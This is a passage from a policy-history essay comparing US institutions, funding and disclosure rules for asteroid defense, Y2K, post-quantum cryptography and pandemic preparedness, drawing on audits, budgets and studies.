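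The new office oversees the search, issues warnings and leads the US government's planning for an impact. In 2014 NASA had no official procedure for telling anyone about a possible impact, but it now has to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies if an object wider than 10 meters has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, and NASA sent the notices.

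The staff of NASA's planetary defense office has grown much less than its duties. In May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant, assisted by one contractor, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Since 2016 it had averaged the equivalent of about 4.5 full-time employees, spread over seven or eight people. Two internal reviews in 2023 identified weaknesses in the office's structure, but officials told the auditors that neither review had led to changes in its staffing, funding or rank.

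Part of the trouble is that the office belongs to NASA's planetary science division, whose other programs exist to answer scientific questions. A search for dangerous asteroids is a public service, closer to weather forecasting, and scientists tend to rank it below a mission to Mars. The NASA Office of Inspector General thinks this is improving, partly because the National Academies' latest ten-year plan for planetary science was the first to include planetary defense.

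Responsibility for deflecting an asteroid stayed unclear for longer than responsibility for finding one. A 2008 law directed the White House to recommend an agency for the job. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission* claims that five administrations failed to respond. That is probably too harsh, because NASA's *National Policy and Planning* lists a letter about near-Earth objects that the White House science office sent to the Senate in October 2010. But several years after that letter, The Space Review criticized US space policy for assigning nobody to carry out a deflection and giving no role to the Defense Department, which would have to supply any nuclear device.

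### Y2K: two years of committees

Organizations that calculated far ahead ran into the Y2K problem first. The Social Security Administration discovered in 1989 that its systems couldn't handle the change of century, as John Koskinen, later the government's Y2K coordinator, recounted in *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998). The federal housing agency had found the same problem by 1993, when it was working with seven-year debt.

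Most other organizations had no such reason to look. In September 1993 Peter de Jager, by then a consultant, published an article, "Doomsday 2000", in the trade paper *Computerworld*. He had been asking audiences of computer professionals whether they were working on the Y2K problem, and considered it a good result if one in ten raised a hand. According to a later account of his campaign in Slate, the specialists he interviewed thought the industry was ignoring the problem.

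The US government's response to Y2K began with a working group that several agencies formed in late 1995. They asked the Social Security staff, who had the most experience, to run it. A House subcommittee held the first hearing in April 1996 and began grading agencies on report cards that July. The same month, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Clinton about a "Year 2000 Time Bomb". Moynihan had asked Congress's research service to study the problem, and its findings were alarming enough that he suggested in the letter putting the military in charge.

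Clinton did not do that, and the working group became a committee of the agencies' chief information officers. It met monthly and dealt with necessary technical questions, such as how to define a Y2K-compliant product in a purchase contract and how federal and state computers should exchange dates. In February 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, added Y2K to its list of high-risk federal operations to draw more attention to it. That May, only 21 percent of the most important systems at the 24 largest agencies were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

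Just over two years before 2000, Senator Robert Bennett called for a Y2K "czar". His subcommittee had been trying to reach industries outside banking, with little success. According to a U.S. Senate account, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion three months later, in February 1998, and Koskinen became its chair.

### What one coordinator could do

The Council's small staff didn't repair any software. Each agency remained responsible for its own systems, so Koskinen had to get results from people who worked for somebody else. It helped that Koskinen held the rank of assistant to the president and had previously spent three years as the senior management official at the White House budget office, which collected the agencies' progress reports.

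Koskinen was most useful in getting other work postponed, because programmers who were rewriting software for a new law or a modernization project weren't fixing dates. Congress agreed to delay parts of a tax reform because the tax agency couldn't program them and also finish its Y2K repairs. The agency that ran Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, announced it would postpone changes required by a budget law. The aviation agency put off upgrades. These agencies' own leaders made the decisions, but Koskinen was pressing others to do the same, and could take a request to Congress or the president if it needed their approval. A committee of information officers could recommend a delay, but it had little chance of persuading a cabinet secretary to hold up a policy the secretary had promised.

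Koskinen also concentrated on the agencies furthest behind. The budget office had sorted the large agencies into three tiers by progress, and in mid-1998 six were in the lowest, including the Defense, Energy and Transportation departments. Koskinen attended the monthly management meetings at all six. By July he had met separately with the heads of 43 agencies. The vice president also met with the leaders of those making too little progress. An agency head who had ignored a committee's memo now had to explain the delay repeatedly, in person, to someone from the White House.

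The auditors also pushed for clearer responsibility below the Council. GAO advised Koskinen in 1998 to assign a lead agency to each priority, and the budget office eventually named one for each of 43 important programs, such as Medicare and food stamps. Many of these programs depended on state governments or contractors. The lead agency had to bring these partners together and make sure the whole program would work, from application to payment.

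Koskinen had no authority outside the government. The Council set up more than 25 working groups, each covering one part of the economy and led by a federal agency that already dealt with that industry. The Energy Department, for example, worked with the association responsible for the reliability of the North American power grid. The association could question electricity companies more easily than the White House could. Through these groups, a few people in Washington reached over 250 organizations. Abroad, the Council helped the UN organize the first meeting of national Y2K coordinators in December 1998, which more than 120 countries attended.

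By December 1999 the agencies reported that 99.9 percent of their most important systems were ready. It is hard to say how much Koskinen contributed to that. Work would have sped up anyway as the date approached, and Congress held more than 100 hearings in four years. Only 13 of the 24 agencies had met the administration's March 1999 target. GAO credited central leadership along with congressional oversight, partnerships and emergency money. The strongest evidence that having a coordinator helped is that Koskinen removed particular obstacles, such as competing projects, that the committees had left in place.

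GAO's auditors wanted to make the arrangement permanent, with a chief information officer for the whole federal government. The White House budget office objected that Y2K had been a single problem with a fixed deadline and no need for long-term research, so it was much simpler than problems like computer security, where the threat keeps changing. The office added that its deputy director for management already had the necessary powers. The auditors answered that this official had too many other duties to give any one problem full attention.

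Both had a point. A temporary coordinator suited Y2K. Its staff also watched for errors on February 29 before the Council closed in the spring of 2000, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported. The threats from asteroids and pandemics have no end date, so someone has to keep watching for them through years in which nothing happens, which is much harder to arrange.

### Cryptography: agencies that already had the job

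For about a decade after Shor's discovery, only a small number of academics worked on replacing public-key cryptography. Some could build on a few encryption and signature methods from the late 1970s that didn't depend on factoring or discrete logarithms. In May 2006 researchers met in Leuven, Belgium, for the first PQCrypto workshop, which became a regular place to present new methods and attack one another's. But companies had no reason to use an unfamiliar method that none of their customers or suppliers supported.

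Two US agencies could change that. The National Security Agency (NSA) approves the cryptography that protects the government's secrets. NIST sets standards for the government's other computers under a 1987 law, and companies around the world tend to follow them. The cryptographers had to convince specialists at these agencies, whose job already included worrying about threats to cryptography, so nobody had to create an office or persuade Congress that quantum computers were dangerous.

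In August 2015 the NSA announced that it was planning a move to quantum-resistant algorithms "in the not distant future". ianG's *NSA has just recommended that Quantum is a threat* (2015) quickly brought the announcement to a cryptography mailing list. The NSA's practical advice surprised people. The agency was a very large customer, and for ten years it had urged its suppliers to adopt Suite B, a set of algorithms that relied on elliptic curves for public-key cryptography. Now it advised suppliers who hadn't yet switched to avoid "a significant expenditure" on doing so, because Suite B would soon be out of date, and to prepare for the next change instead.

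The NSA named no replacement and gave no date for a quantum computer. The only reason it gave was continued progress in quantum research, which left room for theories about its motives. NIST had already held a workshop on new standards in April 2015, so the NSA did not start the search for them on its own. In February 2016 NIST staff announced plans for an open competition at the PQCrypto conference, and in December they published the formal call for proposals, with a deadline in November 2017. Anyone could submit an algorithm or try to break one. NIST had chosen its main encryption standard this way in 2000, so it had a procedure that cryptographers trusted.

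NIST took charge of choosing the algorithms, but getting everyone to install them is a separate and larger job. A 2022 presidential memorandum divided that job among several bodies, including NIST, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency and the White House budget office. This arrangement resembled the Y2K effort before Koskinen, with competent agencies each handling a part, but there was no fixed date to push them to coordinate.

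### How preparedness became the goal

Pandemics already had official bodies, including the US Centers for Disease Control, founded in 1946, and the World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948. But these bodies mostly worked to control diseases that were making people ill at the time. Taking responsibility for an outbreak that hadn't happened required a different way of thinking, and according to the sociologist Andrew Lakoff, much of it came from the military side of government.

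In *Unprepared* (2017) and earlier articles, Lakoff compares two influenza scares. In 1976, a new swine flu killed a soldier at an American army base. Health officials used past epidemics to judge how likely a new one was, and decided to vaccinate the population. In 2005, when officials feared that H5N1 bird flu would start to spread between people, they asked whether the country was prepared. They wanted to know whether hospitals would have enough beds and ventilators, and whether the government could keep working with much of its staff at home.

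Lakoff traces the second set of questions to the Cold War. Civil defense planners couldn't calculate the probability of a nuclear attack from past cases, so they imagined one in detail and looked for what would fail. Emergency managers later used this method for hurricanes and industrial accidents. In the 1990s, specialists in biological weapons brought it to public health. One of them, D. A. Henderson, had led the WHO's campaign to eradicate smallpox. In June 2001, Henderson's center at Johns Hopkins University and other groups ran a tabletop exercise called Dark Winter, in which former officials failed to contain a smallpox attack on the United States.

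The anthrax letters arrived that autumn and killed five people. As with the comet and the meteor, specialists had already described the danger and proposed remedies. They could also argue that the same remedies would help in a natural outbreak, since doctors have to detect a new disease and treat the sick whether or not somebody released it on purpose. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003 and then bird flu led to official plans, according to Think Global Health. In 2006 Congress created the post of assistant secretary for preparedness and response in the US health department, along with an agency to develop medical countermeasures.

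The alliance with biodefense gave public health officials access to people who could get a president's attention. Lakoff thinks it also had two drawbacks. If readiness is judged by how officials perform in an imagined disaster, planners can always imagine a worse one, so the country never counts as prepared. The routine work that an epidemic response depends on, such as running clinics and staffing local health departments, also gets less attention. His history explains well why preparedness took this form, but it can't show that an approach built on routine public health would have received as much money. The neglect of such work before 2001 is a reason to doubt that it would have.

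### The duty to report an outbreak

The main international agreement on epidemics was badly outdated by the 1990s. The International Health Regulations, which bind the WHO's member countries, required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 1995 the members asked for a revision, but they were still working on it eight years later.

SARS sped up the revision of the International Health Regulations. It appeared in southern China in November 2002, and the Chinese government first reported the outbreak to the WHO in February 2003. The old regulations hadn't required it to report the disease. By the summer SARS had infected about 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800. The WHO's members adopted new regulations in May 2005, and these took effect in 2007.

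The 2005 regulations cover any event that might become an international health emergency, including a chemical or radioactive release. A government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event, and must notify the WHO within 24 hours if the event meets the criteria. The WHO may also act on unofficial sources, such as news reports, and ask the government to confirm them. Its director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts, even if the affected country disagrees. Each country must name an office that the WHO can reach at any hour, and must build up its ability to detect and respond to outbreaks.

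The International Health Regulations gave every government a named contact and a specific duty, which neither of the UN-endorsed asteroid groups does. But the WHO can't punish a country that reports late, and a government that reports promptly may lose trade and tourism. Only about one country in five said it had the required capacities by the original deadline of 2012.

### The dispute over the White House directorate

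When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, President Obama appointed Ron Klain, a former chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the American response. Klain left after about four months. By 2016 the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy, had a permanent unit called the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense. It was supposed to watch for outbreaks and coordinate the health, defense and foreign aid agencies before an emergency.

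In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's new national security adviser, merged the National Security Council's global health security directorate with two units that dealt with arms control and weapons of mass destruction. The directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left, and nobody took over his post. The change drew some criticism at the time and much more in March 2020.

Beth Cameron, the directorate's first senior director, argued in the *Washington Post* that closing it had left no clear structure for coordinating preparedness and response. She thought a dedicated unit could have noticed the new coronavirus sooner and pushed the agencies to act, and that the government had lost valuable time without one. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate after Ziemer left, replied in the same newspaper three days later that nobody had dissolved the office. He argued that the council's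 staff had grown too large, that the three units overlapped, and that putting their experts together had made biodefense stronger. He also pointed out that the merged team had gone on to produce a national biodefense strategy in 2018. Bolton likewise said that global health had remained a priority.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Much of the work continued and some of the staff stayed, but the White House no longer had a senior official responsible only for epidemics. Morrison's defense is reasonable if expertise matters most, but weaker if attention does, because the head of the merged unit also had to deal with nuclear and chemical weapons, which produce urgent business nearly every week. GAO had made the same objection in 2000 to leaving computer security with a busy deputy director. Neither argument shows that the old directorate would have changed the course of the pandemic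 in 2020. It had existed for only about two years and, like Koskinen, would have needed the president's backing.

The merger was also easy because the directorate existed only by a president's decision. Kenneth Bernard, a public health doctor, had earlier held a similar White House post from 1998, lost it when George W. Bush took office in 2001, and returned to a new one after the anthrax letters. By contrast, NASA's duty to search for asteroids has been in law since 2005 and has outlasted several presidents, even with very few people to carry it out. Congress also established a White House pandemic office in law in December 2022.

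## Where the money came from

Government bodies put in charge of a threat were not guaranteed money to deal with it. The search for asteroids depended on NASA's annual budget, where it competed with other space projects. Money for pandemic preparedness came mostly from emergency bills passed after an outbreak, though Congress also tried promising companies in advance that it would buy their drugs. Computer owners paid for most of the Y2K repairs, and they will also pay for most of the switch to post-quantum cryptography. For two decades before that switch, modest research grants were enough to fund the work.

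### What voters reward

Politicians may spend too little on preparedness because voters give them no credit for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this idea in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using data from nearly all US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For the three years before each election, they added up federal spending in each county on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They then estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party, allowing for the damage the county had suffered, its previous vote and the national mood.

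Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Government spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet preparedness seems to have been a good investment. A county that received 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles had about 0.1 percent less damage in the next one. Because damage was much larger than preparedness spending, this works out to $7.37 saved in a single cycle for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra assumed that projects such as levees would keep preventing damage, but less as they wore out. With later savings discounted at 4 percent a year, they estimated total savings of about $15 per dollar.

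The $15 figure is uncertain, since the study's margin of error allows a one-cycle saving of anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project is probably worth less because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. Floods and storms also happen often enough for researchers to compare damage with earlier spending, but large asteroid impacts do not.

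It also isn't clear that voters dislike paying in advance. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to a whole community, such as money to clear debris. Since 99.6 percent of preparedness spending was also collective, the study doesn't show whether voters ignored preparedness itself or just rewarded direct payments.

Surveys suggest that people do want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found that a large majority of Americans favored spending more on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less relief. Ballot measures for disaster prevention also passed about as often as other measures. The paper suggests that voters may not hear about prevention spending, while relief arrives when reporters are already covering the disaster. Legislators also tend to underestimate their constituents' interest, according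 to The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. These findings are compatible with the election results, because voters who favor flood defenses may not reward a president for the local levee if they don't know which president paid for it.

### Asteroids: help from the astronauts

Looking for dangerous asteroids is popular too. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey described in Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, 60 percent of Americans called it a top priority for NASA, a larger share than for any other task. Sending astronauts to the Moon and Mars came last. NASA spends far more on astronauts than on the asteroid search, and for several years the search's budget grew mainly when the search could help human spaceflight.

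NASA's spending on planetary defense rose from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023, about 42 times as much. Casey Dreier, head of space policy at The Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, went through a decade of NASA budgets to explain the sudden rise (*How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, 2019) and extended the study in 2023. The case for looking for asteroids had hardly changed as spending grew, so Dreier looked for the cause in NASA's other plans.

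The 2005 law required NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020, but provided no money for the search. For the next five years, NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff.

In early 2010 the White House asked for about $20 million a year for the asteroid search, five times the previous request. The National Research Council had just published a report on what more money could achieve. President Obama was also canceling a program to return astronauts to the Moon, and an asteroid was a possible new destination. NASA wrote in its budget request that the search would find places for astronauts to visit.

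The request doubled to $40 million for fiscal year 2014, when NASA wanted to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. According to Dreier, the White House had already settled on that figure when the Chelyabinsk meteor exploded, shortly before the request came out.

The next jump in funding came from DART, a spacecraft that NASA later crashed into an asteroid to change its orbit. Congress started paying for DART in 2017, before NASA had formally proposed it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to manage. Dreier thinks Maryland's members of Congress probably wanted work for the laboratory's staff. By 2019 DART accounted for $98 million of the $157 million planetary defense budget.

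*How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, the Planetary Society's slides for the 2023 study, summarizes the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". Congress ordered studies or set goals after the near miss of 1989, the comet of 1994 and a brief scare over the asteroid Apophis in 2004. But from 1998 to 2009 the search received at most about $5 million a year.

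This evidence is circumstantial, since it consists of a few increases at one agency that happened to fit other plans. It also understates how useful the unfunded laws were. NASA bases its case for the space telescope it is now building on the 2005 law. In 2022 Republicans on the House science committee cited the same law when they accused NASA of neglecting the telescope.

### A telescope in the wrong competition

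NASA missed the 2020 target by a wide margin. Astronomers had found about 40 percent of the objects by January 2019 and 44 percent by May 2025. Amy Mainzer, the astronomer who leads the telescope project, told a House hearing that month that existing telescopes weren't sensitive enough (Space Foundation, *U.S. House Committee on Science Space and Technology Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee*, 2025). Many asteroids reflect little sunlight but are warm, so an infrared telescope in space can see them better.

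Mainzer's team had proposed such a telescope several times, under the name NEOCam, in NASA's Discovery competition. Discovery funds planetary missions that cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion, and its judges choose mainly on scientific value, which put a telescope meant for public safety at a disadvantage. NEOCam once reached the final round and won money for further design work, but NASA never selected it. The project moved forward only after planetary defense had its own budget line. In September 2019 NASA announced that it would build the telescope, now called NEO Surveyor, without requiring it to win a science competition.

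A separate budget line didn't fully protect the telescope from budget cuts. It needed $170 million for 2023, but NASA, facing rising costs on other planetary missions, asked Congress for only $40 million. Congress provided $90 million. Behind the Black's *NASA approves $1.2 billion asteroid-hunting space telescope* reports that NASA put off the launch by two years and approved a cost of $1.2 billion, about twice an earlier estimate. Part of the increase was an allowance for technical problems and further budget trouble.

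In July 2026 GAO found that NEO Surveyor was still within the cost and schedule limits NASA had set in December 2022, but had little money in reserve. NASA had moved $35 million from the 2026 budget into 2025 to cover a shortage. Faulty detectors and a test chamber that wasn't ready had used up spare time. The team had also discovered that it might need three observations of an asteroid, instead of two, to track its orbit well enough. NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready by late October. Ex Terra's *Planetary Defense Space Telescope Launch Services Contract Awarded* puts the launch no earlier than September 2027. Mainzer expects the survey to reach the 90 percent goal in 10 to 12 years, nearly two decades after the deadline.

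NEO Surveyor has done well in recent budget fights. Congress gave it $300 million for fiscal year 2026, about $34 million more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For fiscal year 2027, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science spending by 46 percent but continuing to fund NEO Surveyor and other missions close to launch (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). Congress hasn't passed the 2027 budget. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, 2026, and the House and Senate proposals for science differ widely, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*.

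Nearly all the recent growth in planetary defense spending has gone to this one spacecraft. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304 million for planetary defense in 2026, of which $266 million is for NEO Surveyor. The remaining $38 million, which has to cover ground-based telescopes, is slightly less than the whole program received in 2014. Under the same plan, planetary defense spending falls from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028. Spending usually drops when a spacecraft is finished, but the plan does not include enough money for another one of similar size.

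### Pandemics: money after each outbreak

Asteroid scares led to laws but little money, while disease scares quickly led to a great deal of it. Unlike an asteroid's near miss, which hurts nobody, an outbreak makes people ill while Congress is debating what to do.

| When Congress acted | Cause | Money provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Anthrax letters | About $940 million for state and local health departments |
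| December 2005 and June 2006 | H5N1 bird flu | $6.1 billion |
| June 2009 | H1N1 swine flu | $7.7 billion |
| December 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | $5.4 billion |
| September 2016 | Zika | $1.1 billion |

Between emergencies, the regular budgets shrank. The program for state and local health departments received $675 million in 2019, about half its 2002 level when adjusted for inflation. Funding for a similar hospital program fell from $515 million in 2004 to $265 million in 2019. Health departments can't easily hire permanent staff with a large sum that may not come again.

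Without a standing fund, new money for the Zika response had to wait for Congress. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February 2016, and Congress took until the end of September to approve a smaller amount. In the meantime the administration used more than $500 million that Congress had provided for Ebola.

Much of the money in the table paid for responses to outbreaks that had already started, so it was closer to the relief spending in Healy and Malhotra's study than to preparedness spending. The big exception was the 2005 and 2006 money for H5N1, which had not caused a pandemic. The government used that money to stockpile antiviral drugs and expand flu vaccine production. Congress approved the first part four months after Hurricane Katrina, when the government was facing harsh criticism for being unprepared.

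### Promising to buy medicines in advance

Yearly budgets are a particular problem for vaccines, which take many years to develop. A vaccine for a disease that hasn't spread yet also has hardly any customers. Suppose it costs $500 million to develop and would earn $1 billion in an outbreak, but the chance of an outbreak while the patent lasts is only one in ten. The expected sales are $100 million, so no company would start if it wanted to make a profit. The public might still gain many times the development cost, since an epidemic can do far more than $5 billion in damage.

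The real costs and revenues are uncertain, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Pandemic Readiness Requires Bold Federal Financing for Vaccines* cites an estimate that 20 years of sales would cover only half the cost of developing a vaccine for an emerging disease. Canadian government scientists had a promising Ebola vaccine by 2005, but nobody had tested it in people when the West African epidemic began in 2014.

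Under Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for government contracts to buy products that were still in development. A company that succeeded was sure of a sale, even if there was never an attack or an outbreak. Setting the money aside for ten years also meant that funding didn't depend on Congress still being concerned about the anthrax letters each year, although Congress later moved some of the money to other programs.

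The guaranteed sale wasn't enough for the large drug companies. Gary Disbrow, who directed the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the US agency that now runs BioShield, blamed the early contracts in *Twenty Years of Project BioShield* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS. Those contracts had fixed prices, so a company bore the whole risk of failure. Small companies that ran into trouble during development often couldn't raise private money to continue. BioShield's first big contract, in November 2004, promised VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The government canceled it two years later, after VaxGen missed a deadline to begin a trial.

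In December 2006 Congress created BARDA to pay for the expensive later stages of development, including large trials. Once a product had enough data for emergency use, BioShield could buy it. Disbrow, who had an interest in praising the program, called the change the biggest boost to BioShield's success. By 2024 regulators had approved 22 products the program had supported, though a count of approvals doesn't show how well the products would work in an attack. Still, the earlier contracts had clearly asked too much of small companies.

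BioShield's purchases reflected its origins in bioterrorism. The program could buy a drug or vaccine only if the Department of Homeland Security had formally found that the threat being treated endangered national security. It bought products for anthrax, smallpox, botulism and radiation sickness. Companies working on coronaviruses had no guaranteed government buyer, even after SARS. Spending on the national stockpile followed similar priorities. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget for most of the previous decade. The stockpile also gave out about 85 million protective masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them.

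Some of these purchases proved useful in natural outbreaks. In 2022 doctors used a smallpox vaccine from the stockpile against mpox, a related disease. But the manufacturer had been making only as much as the US government ordered, and the government had let much of its older supply expire, so doses were short immediately.

BioShield's ten-year fund ended in 2013, and Congress went back to deciding the amount each year. It provided $255 million for 2014, less than half the annual average of the original fund. Disbrow said companies need to know what the government is likely to buy over the next ten years, which they can't learn from an annual budget. Richard Burr, a former senator who helped write the laws, complained at the same event that members of Congress have "very short memories".

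The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) tried to solve the problem internationally, with more attention to natural outbreaks. Prompted by the Ebola epidemic, it launched in January 2017 with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. CEPI pays companies and universities to develop vaccines for diseases with little commercial market, and began with Lassa fever, Nipah and the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome. It funds many vaccines at once because most will fail, and by April 2022 it had 32 candidates.

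CEPI raises money from donors in rounds, so it faces a problem similar to the one with annual budgets. It asked for $3.5 billion for its 2022 to 2026 plan, which ends this month. A fundraising summit in March 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, raised about $1.5 billion.

BARDA's difficulties in 2025 came from a change of policy. In May the US health department canceled about $766 million in awards to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other influenza viruses. In August it began closing 22 BARDA projects on messenger RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that these vaccines don't protect well against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, which many vaccine researchers disputed. Whoever was right, the cancellations give companies a reason to trust the next advance commitment less, and such a commitment is useful only if companies expect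 it to survive a change of administration.

### Y2K: owners paid for their own repairs

Y2K needed much less public money because a company that ignored the problem risked its own payroll and billing systems. The Commerce Department estimated in November 1999 that the United States would spend about $100 billion on Y2K between 1995 and 2001. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion, and companies paid most of the rest.

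Federal agencies underestimated what Y2K repairs would cost. In February 1997 the White House budget office put the total at $2.3 billion, a little over a quarter of the final figure. Many agencies were still listing their systems and didn't know what testing would cost. In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, including $1.1 billion for defense. As emergency money, it didn't count against the limits on ordinary spending, and agencies didn't have to wait for the next annual budget. Congress could be generous partly because it knew when the expense would end.

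The $100 billion probably overstates the cost of protection. In 1996 an American accounting panel decided that companies had to subtract the cost of Y2K repairs from their profits in the year they did the work. Companies could usually spread the cost of a new system over several years. This gave them a reason to replace old software rather than repair it, and some got a better accounting or inventory system as well as correct dates. They would have needed to buy some of those systems within a few years anyway.

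### Cryptography: cheap research, expensive replacement

Mathematicians did not need a quantum computer to look for encryption that would resist one, so the early research was cheap. One of the larger projects, the European Union's PQCRYPTO, received about €4 million over three years starting in 2015, shared among 11 universities and companies. NIST also got a great deal of work without paying for it. Universities, companies or existing grants paid for the time of the researchers who submitted the 69 first-round proposals to its competition, and other researchers tried to break the proposals so they could publish the results.

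In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving the federal government's most important systems to post-quantum cryptography between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion, well over a thousand times the PQCRYPTO budget. The estimate leaves out military and intelligence systems. Much of the expense comes from replacing equipment that can't be updated because its cryptography is built into the hardware. The White House called the figure very uncertain, since agencies were still finding out where they used vulnerable encryption. Cost estimates for Y2K repairs rose as the work went on, which is a reason to expect this one to rise too.

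The estimate also assumed that agencies would have about a decade to finish, long enough to wait for some equipment to wear out before replacing it. If agencies adopt anything like the 2027 deadline that Anthropic and OpenAI have set for themselves, they will have to throw away working machines and compete for the same specialists.

Nobody has a comparable figure for the private sector. Some of the change costs users nothing, because companies such as Google have added post-quantum encryption to browsers in ordinary updates. Hospitals, factories and banks also have older machines that don't get such updates, and their owners have less reason to pay for this change than they had to pay for Y2K repairs. A company that failed to fix its dates would have suffered the consequences itself within days. If a hospital leaves its encryption unchanged and someone reads the records in 2040, most of the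 harm will fall on the patients.

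## Deadlines, disclosure rules and purchasing requirements

Companies owned most of the computers with a date problem, and they own most of the ones with vulnerable encryption today. Koskinen's Y2K council couldn't order companies to fix their computers, and a deadline alone has little effect, as NASA showed when it missed the 2020 target for its asteroid survey. But a company that fell behind on Y2K could get into trouble with its shareholders, bank, customers and insurers well before January 2000. The move to post-quantum cryptography has more official deadlines, but fewer people can enforce them.

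### Telling shareholders and satisfying examiners

Public companies in the United States must warn investors about anything likely to affect their finances significantly. Many said little about Y2K because they expected to finish their repairs. In August 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, told companies to report on Y2K if they hadn't finished assessing their systems, or if date failures would seriously harm them if they made no repairs. Almost any company that depended on computers met the second condition, however well its repairs were going.

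The SEC required companies to describe their progress on Y2K repairs, their costs, their contingency plans, and the worst outcome they considered reasonably likely. They also had to cover equipment with built-in chips, such as factory controls, and any supplier whose failure could seriously hurt them. The SEC didn't require the repairs themselves, so a company could legally report that it was far behind, but it then had to explain itself to investors. Lawyers drafted many of these reports in such vague terms that investors would have struggled to compare two companies.

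Bank regulators could go further by inspecting the work and ordering a bank to do more. They set deadlines for each stage so that they could identify a bank that was behind while it still had time to catch up. Banks had to mostly finish testing their own critical systems by the end of 1998 and have the repaired versions largely in use by June 1999. In November 1997 regulators issued a formal order against Putnam-Greene Financial, a small banking company in Georgia that had done too little to prepare.

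By November 1999 regulators had inspected every American bank, probably 9,000 to 10,000 of them, and rated over 99 percent satisfactory. Edward Kelley, a Federal Reserve governor, gave those figures in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Y2K seems like a joke now*. Kelley was describing the regulators' own work and had good reason to reassure depositors. But the examiners had visited the banks, while investors had to rely on what companies wrote about themselves.

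### The pressure on one company

Suppose that in 1998 a publicly traded company makes brake parts for a large carmaker. The carmaker keeps only a few days' worth of parts, so a failure at the brake factory could stop its assembly line. The carmaker sends the company a long questionnaire about the company's computers, may send an inspector, and can move its orders to a competitor if it doesn't like the answers. American carmakers used a shared questionnaire, so suppliers didn't have to fill in a different one for each customer.

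Regulators had told banks to check whether their large borrowers were ready, since a borrower whose factory stops may not repay its loan. Through the banks, examiners influenced companies they had no power to inspect.

The brake maker's insurer may exclude losses from date errors from its liability policy, as many American insurers did. The insurer may also ask for evidence of repairs before renewing the policy that covers directors against personal lawsuits. The auditor checks how the accounts treat the cost of repairs and has to consider whether a failure could put the company out of business. The SEC requires the company to report on all this, including its own suppliers, so the brake maker sends them questionnaires of its own.

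The carmaker, bank and insurer were mostly protecting themselves, which made them persistent. Harihareswara (2019), in *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change*, checked academic studies of Y2K to test a programmer's claim that only public panic had made executives act. According to the studies, pressure came from regulators, industry groups, insurers and auditors as well as the press. People inside a company also had to believe that its computer department wasn't exaggerating the problem to gain influence. Harihareswara spent only a few hours on the question, so this is a rough guide to the research.

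Small businesses faced much less of this pressure. A family-owned machine shop had no public shareholders and perhaps no customer large enough to inspect it. Surveys in 1998 and 1999 found that many small firms planned to wait and fix whatever broke.

### Protection for honest answers

Companies often answered the questionnaires evasively. If a manufacturer wrote that its product was ready and the product then failed, a customer could use that statement against the manufacturer in court. Lawyers therefore advised clients to say as little as possible, even when another company needed the test results.

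Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. A company was generally liable for a false statement about Y2K only if the other side had clear and convincing evidence that the company knew the statement was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless about the truth. If the company labeled a statement a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure", an opponent usually couldn't use it in court to prove that its contents were true. The law also let competitors share information about repairs without breaking antitrust rules. It didn't protect what companies told investors in reports to the SEC.

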